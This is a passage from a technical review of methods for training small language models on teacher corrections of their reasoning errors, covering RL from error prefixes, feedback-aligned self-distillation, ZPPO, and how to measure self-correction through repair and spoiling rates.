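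The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family as the teacher. The student first learned from about 4,100 complete teacher solutions, and then from about 10,000 of its own corrected ones. A final stage used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student writes several attempts and training makes the better ones more probable. The version used here, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

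$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, two right answers in eight attempts give the right ones an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing.

In student-centred distillation, the RL attempts start from the correct steps before the student's original error. A correct final answer earns the largest reward. A failed attempt still earns 0.5 if its first new step matches the teacher's correction, or 0.1 if that step is well formed and differs from the original error.

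The table gives scores on MATH-500 and the average over eight tests, four of mathematics and four of factual questions that require searching.

| Training | MATH-500 | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's complete solutions | 72.8 | 43.0 |
| Corrected student solutions | 73.4 | 46.1 |
| Corrected solutions, then RL from the start of the problem | 78.0 | 48.4 |
| Corrected solutions, then RL from the correct prefix, no partial rewards | 80.6 | 49.7 |
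| Corrected solutions, then RL from the correct prefix, with partial rewards | 82.0 | 52.3 |
| The teacher itself, without training | 77.4 | 51.1 |

Training on corrected student solutions beat training on the teacher's complete solutions by 3.1 points on average for the same number of tasks, but by only 0.6 points on MATH-500. RL added twice the average gain. Starting RL at the correct prefix added 3.9 points, and the partial rewards added 2.6. The three RL runs used the same data and training procedure, so extra text from the teacher can't explain the differences between them.

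DPO on the same corrections barely improved on SFT. The paper attributes this to DPO having only one preferred step for each prefix, whereas RL tries many continuations and learns which succeed. On 200 held-out tasks that the student had failed even after five corrections, SFT raised accuracy from zero to 17.3% for mathematics and 20.4% for search, and RL raised it further to 24.3% and 26.3%.

### Training only on what follows the first error

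*CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested the choice of starting point more thoroughly, though not on mathematics. Its student models diagnosed faults in air-conditioning systems, identified respiratory diseases and judged insider-trading cases. In each domain, a solution goes from evidence to a mechanism to a conclusion.

The teacher, Qwen3.7-max, has the known conclusion and a written set of rules for the domain. It marks each of the student's steps as verified, violated or unresolved. The first violated step counts as the first error, and the method uses an attempt only if the teacher has verified every step before that error. The student, Qwen3-8B, then trains on continuations from those verified steps. In SFT, it learns from repaired continuations, with no loss on the prefix, and in RL, it generates its own. In both stages, the student's prompt includes the rule it broke but not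 the correct conclusion. After each round, the student makes new attempts and the teacher marks them.

The table gives averages over the three domains. A solution counts as fully valid only if every step is sound.

| Training | Fully valid solutions | Right conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 52.6% | 68.2% |
| Teacher-corrected student attempts, without locating the error | 59.7% | 72.9% |
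| **CausalOPD** | **83.2%** | **88.6%** |
| RL on the whole solution, with the same rewards | 64.4% | 77.1% |
| Errors from the first round only | 74.2% | 82.7% |
| No SFT on repaired continuations | 77.3% | 85.0% |
| Evidence, mechanism and conclusion errors all trained together | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| Teacher judges without the written rules | 60.7% | 73.9% |

Restricting RL to the part of each attempt after the first error raised valid solutions by 18.7 points and used 37% fewer training tokens per update. Shorter training text explains at most part of the gain, since Zhang and colleagues recovered only 41% of it, or about 8 points, when they restarted from a random step.

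Using the frozen stock of errors lowered performance by 9.0 points with the same training budget, which is more direct evidence of staleness than Bao and colleagues' critique scores. In the air-conditioning task, the share of attempts with a detected error fell from 35% to 2% over training, and the types of error also changed. Errors about evidence almost disappeared, while the share of errors that were in the conclusion grew from 11% to 33%.

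These students had an unusually reliable teacher. When checked against independently prepared solutions, it located the first error exactly in 97% to 98% of cases, far better than any model Srivatsa and colleagues tested. Without the written rules, CausalOPD fell below RL on whole solutions, so a teacher that judges badly can cancel the benefit of a precise starting point. Arithmetic word problems rarely come with rules that a teacher could use to catch an omission, such as a forgotten jar.

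### Why the exact step matters here

The step number made little difference to the performance of An and colleagues' student, probably because the rest of the correction also showed where the error was. In RL from a prefix, however, the error's location determines what text the student starts with and which steps training can change.

Marking an error too late can remove the learning signal entirely. In the marbles solution, if the teacher marks Step 4 instead of Step 3, the prefix already contains 160 + 20 = 180. A student that continues consistently will answer 180 every time, so all its attempts fail and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The student can succeed only by correcting the prefix, which is useful practice in recovery but doesn't train it to write the sum correctly. If the teacher marks Step 2 instead, the student only has to work out 80 / 4 again, which wastes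 some effort.

Restarting at a random step causes both kinds of mistake, often by several steps. Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller loss, but they moved the boundary by a single step in some of their traces, and they used SFT, where the teacher had already written a correct continuation. The two results are therefore compatible.

### Feedback that follows the student's own steps

The teacher's text can also show the student which of its words to change, without becoming a target. In self-distillation, the student writes a solution $y$ and then reads feedback on it. Training compares the probability of each token with and without the feedback in the prompt:

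$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \text{feedback}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A positive $A_t$ makes the student more likely to produce the token later without feedback, and a negative one makes it less likely. If feedback about the missing jar lowers the probability of starting the sum with 160 from 60% to 6%, then $A_t$ for that token is log 0.1, or about −2.3.

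Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) compares using a reference solution as feedback with using feedback that follows the student's attempt step by step. The step-by-step feedback copies the correct steps almost word for word and rewrites the wrong ones in the student's style. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the larger QwQ-32B wrote this feedback.

On a solution with one wrong step, the aligned feedback gave strongly negative values at that step and positive values before it. The reference solution gave negative values almost everywhere because it penalized every difference from its own route, including correct steps. When the student's whole approach was wrong, the two kinds of feedback had nearly the same effect, because the critic had no correct steps to keep and wrote its own complete solution.

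The student trained with aligned feedback scored an average of 5 points higher over 12 attempts per problem than the one trained with reference solutions, and 16 points higher than one trained with GRPO. The 5-point gap is uncertain because it corresponds to only one and a half of the test's 30 problems, and because Gensyn reports the best checkpoint for each measure. The two kinds of feedback also had different writers. Having QwQ-32B rewrite the reference solutions in its own style would have separated the effect of alignment from that of the writer.

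A model tends to repeat text it has just read, so when the feedback copies correct steps, the positive values on those steps may partly measure repetition. This does no harm, but a critic that copies a wrong step would strengthen it in the same way.

### Keeping the teacher's text in the prompt

*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ZPPO), from NVIDIA, addresses the problems on which all of the student's attempts fail. It puts the teacher's text in the prompt and trains only on what the student writes in response. Adding a teacher's solution to the group of attempts instead would restore a learning signal, but it would train the student towards text that it would almost never write itself.

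The student attempts each question eight times. If it gets fewer than half right, it may receive the question again in two other forms:

- With a pair of candidate solutions, a correct one from the teacher and a wrong one from the student, in random order. The prompt reveals that one is right, but not which.
- With all its wrong answers, marked as wrong, and the reasoning behind them.

The teacher first shortens each candidate solution to at most five lines. For the marbles problem, the student might see one short solution ending in 260 and another ending in 180, and have to work out which one counts every jar. The student then writes eight new attempts, which earn rewards in the usual way. Hard questions that the student fails are stored and repeated until it solves them at least half the time without help.

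The students were four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and the teacher had 27 billion. The students trained on questions about images and were tested on images, text and video. The comparison models trained with ordinary GRPO and the same store of hard questions. Among the questions that the 2-billion-parameter student failed in all eight attempts and that later came up again, 28% reached 50% accuracy with ZPPO, compared with 4% with GRPO.

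Hiding which candidate was right proved essential. The table shows variants of the first prompt with the 2-billion-parameter student. GPT-6 Astra judged how many of the student's responses copied a candidate.

| Added to GRPO | Copied responses | Text tests | Image tests | Video tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 47.4% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Unlabelled pair | 14% | 49.1% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
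| Pair with the teacher's solution labelled | 79% | 46.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Correct solution only | 87% | 46.3% | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Pair from an unrelated question | 3% | 46.9% | 58.4% | 61.4% |

With only the correct solution in the prompt, the student answered 88% of the questions correctly from the start, but ended up worse than with no help. This supports Shen and colleagues' warning about students that borrow from a reference solution, and here the student borrowed during training.

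### An and colleagues' format with a newer teacher

The ZPPO experiments include a control that reuses An and colleagues' correction format. At each of 200 training steps, it takes up to 96 of the questions the student has just found hardest. The 27-billion-parameter teacher reads each question with one randomly chosen wrong attempt and writes a correction, which must pass an answer filter.

Each remaining correction becomes two SFT examples. In one, the prompt contains the question, the wrong attempt and a "correct" tag, and the target is the correction. In the other, the prompt contains the question and an "incorrect" tag, and the target is the wrong attempt. This second format comes from another method of learning from labelled mistakes. In tests, the student's prompt contains the question and the "correct" tag.

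The table gives average scores in percent for the two smaller students. Every trained student had the store of hard questions.

| Training | 0.8B: text | 0.8B: images | 0.8B: video | 2B: text | 2B: images | 2B: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 41.0 | 48.3 | 45.3 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Imitating fresh teacher solutions | 22.5 | 41.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 57.3 | 58.6 |
| Corrections | 23.8 | 41.9 | 46.7 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
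| GRPO | 28.7 | 45.5 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| ZPPO | 33.1 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 50.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 |

Training on corrections helped the students slightly on image questions, the kind used in training, but made them worse on text and video. These students scored 1.6 to 4.9 points below plain GRPO in every column, and 3.9 to 9.3 points below ZPPO. Every correction addressed a current error, so keeping the corrections up to date was not enough to make this kind of SFT competitive.

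However, the control isn't a fair test of An and colleagues' method, which mixed corrections with a larger number of ordinary solutions and never trained on wrong ones. In the control, half the examples had a wrong attempt as the target. Only these examples had prompts containing a question without an earlier attempt, as the test prompts did, so only the tag distinguished the test prompts from them. Pan and colleagues had already found that training on labelled mistakes gave worse results than training on fresh solutions.

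Corrections did beat fresh solutions from the same teacher in all six columns, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. This comparison isn't exact either, because students that imitated fresh solutions learned the teacher's probabilities for every token, and from many more texts. On text and video, where both methods made students worse, corrections may have done less harm because there were fewer of them, but that wouldn't explain their small lead on images.

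### Marking, hinting or rewriting

These methods ask very different amounts of the teacher:

| Help | Example | Teacher calls |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the first error | CausalOPD, during RL | One check of each attempt, and more to score the new continuations |
| Give a hint without the answer | A control in the ZPPO experiments | Four solutions and one hint per hard question |
| Rewrite one step | Student-centred distillation | One to find the error and one to replace it, then a check of the new attempt |
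| Rewrite everything from the first error | The correction control | One per hard question |
| Rewrite the attempt step by step | Aligned feedback | One long response per attempt |
| Show a right and a wrong solution | ZPPO | Four solutions per question, easy or hard, and a short summary of each candidate used |

Rewriting one step takes few tokens. In student-centred distillation, the teacher's prompts and responses averaged 811 tokens for a mathematics task that needed one correction, and most tasks needed at most one. ZPPO uses the most teacher computation. With up to 480 questions per training step, its teacher writes as many as 1,920 solutions, compared with 96 corrections in the control. Because the teacher works in parallel with the student, training the 2-billion-parameter model on 64 H100 processors took only 10 hours longer than with GRPO (79 hours versus 69). Reference solutions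 take less work than aligned feedback in the long run, since researchers can reuse them for any attempt and any student.

Whether a mark is enough depends on how often the student can reach the right answer from the correct prefix by itself. If it succeeds 20% of the time, 83% of eight-attempt groups contain at least one success, and RL can learn from them. If it succeeds 1% of the time, only 8% of groups do, and most of the training is wasted. In that case, the teacher should supply something the student lacks, such as the next step.

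Hints lie between the two, but the evidence for them is weak. In the ZPPO experiments, adding hints to GRPO raised image scores by 1.7 points for the smallest student and 1.2 for the next smallest. It hardly changed text scores and slightly lowered video scores. The teacher wrote these hints from its own correct solution without seeing the student's attempt. A hint aimed at the first error might work better, and would need only one teacher call if the teacher can find that error reliably.

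## Testing whether the trained model corrects itself

To tell whether the student repairs its errors or avoids making them, researchers have to score its first answer separately from the one it gives after checking its work. They also need to test error recognition and error recovery separately.

| Measurement | How to take it | Example from the marbles problem |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | Score the answers before any self-check | The first answer is 260 |
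| Repair rate | Find the share of wrong first answers that become right | 180 becomes 260 |
| Spoiling rate | Find the share of right first answers that become wrong | 260 becomes 180 |
| Error recognition | Show the student sound and flawed partial solutions and ask which contain an error | It accepts 2 × 80 = 160 and flags 160 + 20 = 180 |
| Error recovery | Let the student continue from an error prefix | It continues from 160 + 20 = 180 and still reaches 260 |

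### What a self-check gains and loses

Let $a$ be the first-attempt accuracy, $r$ the repair rate and $s$ the spoiling rate. Accuracy after the self-check is then

$$a(1-s) + (1-a)\,r.$$

Suppose a student answers 1,000 problems and gets 700 right at the first attempt. Repairing 20% of the 300 wrong answers gains 60. If the student also spoils 5% of its right answers, it loses 35 and ends with 725, or 72.5%. If it spoils 10%, it loses 70 and ends with 69%, which is worse than not checking at all. The gains and losses cancel when

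$$s = \frac{r(1-a)}{a} = \frac{60}{700},$$

or about 8.6%.

This break-even point drops quickly as the student improves, because a better student has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. If a student repairs 20% of its wrong answers, it breaks even by spoiling 20% of its right answers when it starts at 50% accuracy, but only 2.2% when it starts at 90%. Self-checking that helps a weak student can therefore harm a strong one that checks no more carefully.

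Recognition also needs two numbers, as in ProcessBench: the share of errors caught and the share of sound solutions accepted.

### Self-checks without special training

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper found that self-correction could improve the style and quality of a model's output, but that on reasoning tasks the models struggled to find and fix errors without outside feedback. Some attempts turned right answers into wrong ones and lowered the overall score.

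Some methods from that time seemed to do better because they used the known answer to decide when to stop correcting. Yang and colleagues point out that Reflexion and a similar method, RCI, did this. It sets the spoiling rate to zero, so the student in the example above would reach 76% no matter how many right answers it would otherwise have spoiled. Outside a test, though, the student has no answer key to use in deciding when to stop.

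A model can detect an error and still fail to correct it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* gives an example from Qwen2-7B after ordinary SFT. The problem is to find the percentage of each working day a custodian spends cleaning if he has five 8-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes per classroom. The model divided the total of 1,200 minutes by the 480 minutes in a single day and got 250%. It flagged this result as impossible and rechecked its steps, but repeated the same calculation several times. After the paper's correction training, the model also got 250% at first and misidentified the faulty step twice. It then accounted for the work being spread over five days and reached the right answer, 50%.

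### One reported gain, taken apart

Yang and colleagues report that a self-check raised the accuracy of their trained Qwen student by a further 5 to 6 points, while other models gained little or got worse. This gain is the share of answers the student corrected minus the share it spoiled. The student scored 70.2% on MATH. If that was its first-attempt accuracy, then to gain 5 points it would have to correct 17% of its wrong answers if it spoiled no right ones, 29% if it spoiled 5% of its right answers, and 40% if it spoiled 10%.

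The other test of self-correction, in which the same student corrected 46% of a set of flawed solutions, allows a rough check. At that rate, the student would gain almost 14 points on MATH before any losses, so a net rise of 5 to 6 points would mean it had changed 11% to 12% of its answers that were right to wrong ones. Alternatively, it may have corrected far fewer errors on new problems. The test couldn't measure how often the student would spoil a right solution, because the set contained only flawed ones.

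### Students trained to check their answers

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates. Its training texts contain up to three of the student's own wrong attempts, each followed by a check that rejects it, and then a right attempt with a check that accepts it. The checks test an answer without solving the problem again. For example, if 27 plus twice a number is 39 and the student answers 6, the check calculates 27 + 2 × 6 = 39. SFT used 3,100 to 4,600 of these texts per student, with no loss on the wrong attempts. RL then based rewards on either the last answer alone or every attempt and check.

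The published rates correspond exactly to whole numbers of problems if the test was MATH-500. That makes it possible to work out the first-attempt accuracy and the effect of the self-check:

| Student and training | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end | Effect of self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, SFT | 57.0% | 43 of 215 | 24 of 285 | 60.8% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen2-7B, RL on every attempt and check | 59.4% | 45 of 203 | 16 of 297 | 65.2% | +5.8 |
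| Qwen2-7B, RL on the last answer | 56.0% | 43 of 220 | 11 of 280 | 62.4% | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT | 81.6% | 6 of 92 | 8 of 408 | 81.2% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL on every attempt and check | 82.0% | 11 of 90 | 6 of 410 | 83.0% | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL on the last answer | 82.4% | 12 of 88 | 4 of 412 | 84.0% | +1.6 |

These final scores are within half a point of the published ones, except for Qwen2-7B with RL on the last answer, where Ma and colleagues report 64.8%.

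Self-checking clearly helped the weaker student, and RL improved it mainly by making the student spoil fewer correct answers. The stronger student gained very little from it. After SFT alone, its self-check was slightly harmful, and even after RL, the difference between 12 repairs and 4 spoiled answers could be due to chance. Ma and colleagues emphasise that this student's MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 81.6% with SFT, but by this count the whole rise came from its first answers.

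The students also flagged far more errors than they repaired. After RL on the last answer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B flagged 70% of wrong answers but repaired only 14%, and Qwen2-7B flagged 87% and repaired 20%. On two tests outside mathematics, RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's repair rate even though the model flagged slightly fewer errors. On StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts, the repair rate rose from 19% to 25% while the share of errors flagged fell from 75% to 72%.

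In August 2026, *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* compared correction methods using a different measure, the share of right answers among solutions in which the student corrected itself. This was 46.5% for S2R and 45.3% for LEMMA, but only 28.8% and 23.9% for the paper's own two variants, which had higher overall accuracy. The paper suggests that its students correct themselves mainly on harder problems, where fewer solutions reach the right answer. The measure also counts solutions in which the student harmlessly "corrected" a sound step, so it can't replace the repair and spoiling rates.

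### When correction practice improves the first answer

Training a student model on corrections can mostly improve its first answers. Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) found this in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, which used no teacher. Two small models answered factual questions, revised their answers, and trained on the revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The loss covered only the revised answers, and the process ran for up to ten rounds.

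In the best version, Phi3-mini's first answers improved from 29.4% to 39.2%, and its revised answers reached 39.4%. The model had become better at the task, but by then revising added almost nothing. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's revised answers did not score higher than its first answers in any version. These scores are the best of all rounds on the test questions, so they somewhat overstate performance, and 500 questions are too few to establish small differences.

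Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tried keeping revisions in which a correct answer stayed correct. These examples didn't improve the best score for revised answers in any setting and sometimes lowered it for Phi3-mini, even though they should teach a model when to leave its answer alone. Discouraging needless changes may therefore take more than adding examples of unchanged answers.

### Recovering without recognising the error

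*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, an October 2026 paper by Haoyi Qiu and Akshat Agarwal, tests recognition and recovery separately. It studies self-distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with the reference solution in its prompt, and it tests what this copy can do with the solution. The models are Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, set to reason at length before answering.

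To measure recovery, Qiu and Agarwal took 50 flawed solutions from each model. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, independently marked the first passage with an error, and Qiu and Agarwal cut each solution just after the later of the two marks. The frozen copy then wrote four continuations of each. A continuation counted as a recovery only if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution.

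To test recognition, they used 200 pairs of prefixes per model, each pair taken from one solution. One prefix ended before the error and the other after it. The copy had to judge whether each prefix contained an error. The table gives percentages first without the reference solution and then with it.

| Model | Recovered from the error | Flagged the flawed prefix | Accepted the sound prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
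| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.5 → 74.5 | 23.0 → 25.5 | 56.0 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 → 88.5 | 14.5 → 13.0 | 78.5 → 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 → 88.5 | 18.5 → 16.5 | 86.0 → 89.0 |

Adding the reference solution to the prompt raised recovery by 22.5 to 26 points but hardly changed recognition. A solution to a different problem lowered recovery by 7 to 15 points, so the benefit didn't come from having more mathematical text. With the reference solution, the 8B model recovered from almost nine in ten errors but flagged only one in six. It also failed to accept 11% of the sound prefixes, so its flags were weak evidence of an error.

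Some of the failures were responses with no usable verdict, which counted as wrong. This matters for the smallest model, where they made up 21% of responses, compared with only 3% for the 8B model with the reference solution. A more serious limitation is that the recognition test's prompt told the models not to solve the whole problem. This discouraged them from continuing until they reached a contradiction, which may be how they normally find errors and which the recovery test allowed. The two tests also used different sets of prefixes.

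The results are still consistent with the copy using the reference solution to solve the problem again without working out what went wrong. The gap was wider on the hardest MATH problems. With the reference solution, the 8B model recovered from 96% of errors instead of 37%, but the share of flawed prefixes it flagged fell from 40% to 20%. The recognition test had only 50 pairs for these problems, so that fall may be noise.

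In a related test, the models retried MATH problems that they had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. Access to the reference solution raised the 4B model's success rate from 1% to 64%. However, GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed the confirmed improvements from all three models and judged that a third closely reproduced the reference solution and fewer than half were self-contained.

### Training on verified corrections

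Qiu and Agarwal then tested whether training on carefully checked corrections helps a student recover from errors by itself. They used the 4B and 8B models, each with problems it had solved on some attempts but not others. GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in a failed attempt and wrote a repair instruction that didn't give away the answer. A frozen copy of the student, with the reference solution and this instruction in its prompt, wrote four continuations from the error prefix. They kept only complete continuations with the right answer and self-contained reasoning, and trained the student on the shortest one for each problem.

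This left 125 corrections for the 4B student and 102 for the 8B student. Qiu and Agarwal kept 25 and 20 of these, respectively, for testing. They compared ordinary self-distillation with runs in which SFT on corrections replaced 25%, 50% or all of the 48 training updates. In the SFT updates, the loss was not computed on the error prefix. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds. The last column shows the average across five recent sets of competition problems.

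| Student | Training | Loss per token on unseen corrections | Right from the error prefix | Right from the start | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 0.414 | 91.5% | 88.0% | 60.4% |
| 4B | Self-distillation only | 0.441 | 93.8% | 89.5% | 60.2% |
| 4B | 25% corrections | 0.404 | 92.0% | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| 4B | 50% corrections | 0.384 | 89.3% | 91.0% | 56.5% |
| 4B | Corrections only | 0.361 | 87.7% | 87.2% | 53.2% |
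| 8B | None | 0.418 | 86.3% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 8B | Self-distillation only | 0.415 | 88.5% | 90.2% | 63.5% |
| 8B | 25% corrections | 0.404 | 87.9% | 89.6% | 62.5% |
| 8B | 50% corrections | 0.397 | 87.1% | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| 8B | Corrections only | 0.385 | 86.9% | 90.6% | 60.1% |

Students trained on more corrections were better at predicting new ones. For the 4B student, the typical probability of each token in an unseen correction rose from 66% to 70%. Yet every student trained on corrections recovered less often than the one trained only by self-distillation. Some still recovered slightly more often than the untrained model. The 4B student with 25% corrections beat it by half a point, and all three 8B students beat it by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

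Training only on corrections also lowered the average on competition problems, by 7.25 points for the 4B student and 2.42 for the 8B student. Failing to begin a correction was only part of the 4B student's problem. When Qiu and Agarwal supplied the first 32 tokens of one, the student reached the right answer 85.8% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the untrained model.

To find the cause of the damage, they trained the 4B student on other texts with the same number of updates and matched lengths:

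| Training text for the 4B student | Right from the error prefix | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 87.7% | 53.2% |
| Its own correct solutions to the same problems | 88.3% | 59.7% |
| Corrections of the 76 errors it could also recover from unaided | 85.2% | 53.2% |
| Its own unaided recoveries from those 76 errors | 87.5% | 59.5% |

The harm to the competition score came from the corrections themselves, even though a copy of the same model had written them and they had passed every check. Repeating SFT on a small set of problems had little effect on the score. The error prefixes did no great damage either, since the student's own recoveries started from the same prefixes.

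One possible reason is that the copy wrote the corrections with access to the reference solution, so they may contain steps that the student wouldn't take by itself. The corrections are also short, which could have taught the student to stop too soon. After training only on corrections, 0.2% of the 4B student's competition answers reached the length limit, down from 2.6%. Matching the number of training tokens doesn't necessarily remove this effect, because a long recovery cut to the length of a short correction loses its ending.

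The experiment was a small pilot, and its students had little room to improve. The untrained 4B model already recovered in 183 of 200 attempts, and each test problem counted for 4 or 5 points. Runs that trained only on corrections repeated each one 15 to 19 times. Corrections replaced self-distillation, so the runs don't show the effect of adding corrections to other training.

The teacher was also a copy of the student. GPT-5.6-Sol found the errors and wrote the instructions, but the students never trained on its text or learned to write a diagnosis. The results give reason not to judge corrections by how well a student learns to predict them, but they don't show that corrections written by a stronger model would fail in the same way.

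### Comparisons that a fair test needs

The comparison student should train on the same questions as the student that learns from corrections, because choosing problems that the student has failed can help even without corrections, by concentrating training where there is most to learn. Both students should then answer the same test questions, so that researchers can count how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

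Both students should also train on the same number of tokens, as An and colleagues arranged. They should get the same number of tokens at test time too, because a self-check gives the student more text in which to find the answer. A student without correction training could use those tokens to solve the problem again, so a self-check has little value unless it beats a second attempt.

Another copy of the student should train on fresh solutions by the same teacher, without any corrections. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison between S2R, which teaches models to check and correct their own work, and training on about as many long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a stronger reasoning model. Before RL, S2R's average over seven tests was 0.9 points higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.4 higher for Qwen2-7B, but 2.8 lower for Llama-3.1-8B. Learning to check and correct was therefore not clearly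 better than learning from complete solutions.

In another of Qiu and Agarwal's experiments, the student improved more when the teacher wasn't given the reference solution, the supposed source of the gain. The teacher reasoned at length, and the student it trained answered without extended reasoning. The 4B student's competition score rose from 16% to 29% with the reference solution in the teacher's prompt, and to 44% without it.

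The untrained student should be retested under the same conditions as the trained model, with a prompt that suits it. Ma and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 58.3% on GSM8K before S2R training and 91.9% to 93.2% after it, but Qwen's developers measured 91.6% without that training. Most of the apparent gain may come from the prompt or answer format, a problem that also affects the disputed baseline in *SuperCorrect*.

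Finally, researchers should repeat the training with several seeds and report the spread. For Qiu and Agarwal's 4B student with 50% corrections, the 95% interval for accuracy from the start of the problem ran from 88.6% to 92.9%. This interval is wider than the gap between any two 4B students on this measure, and wider than many gains that papers on correction traces report from a single run.
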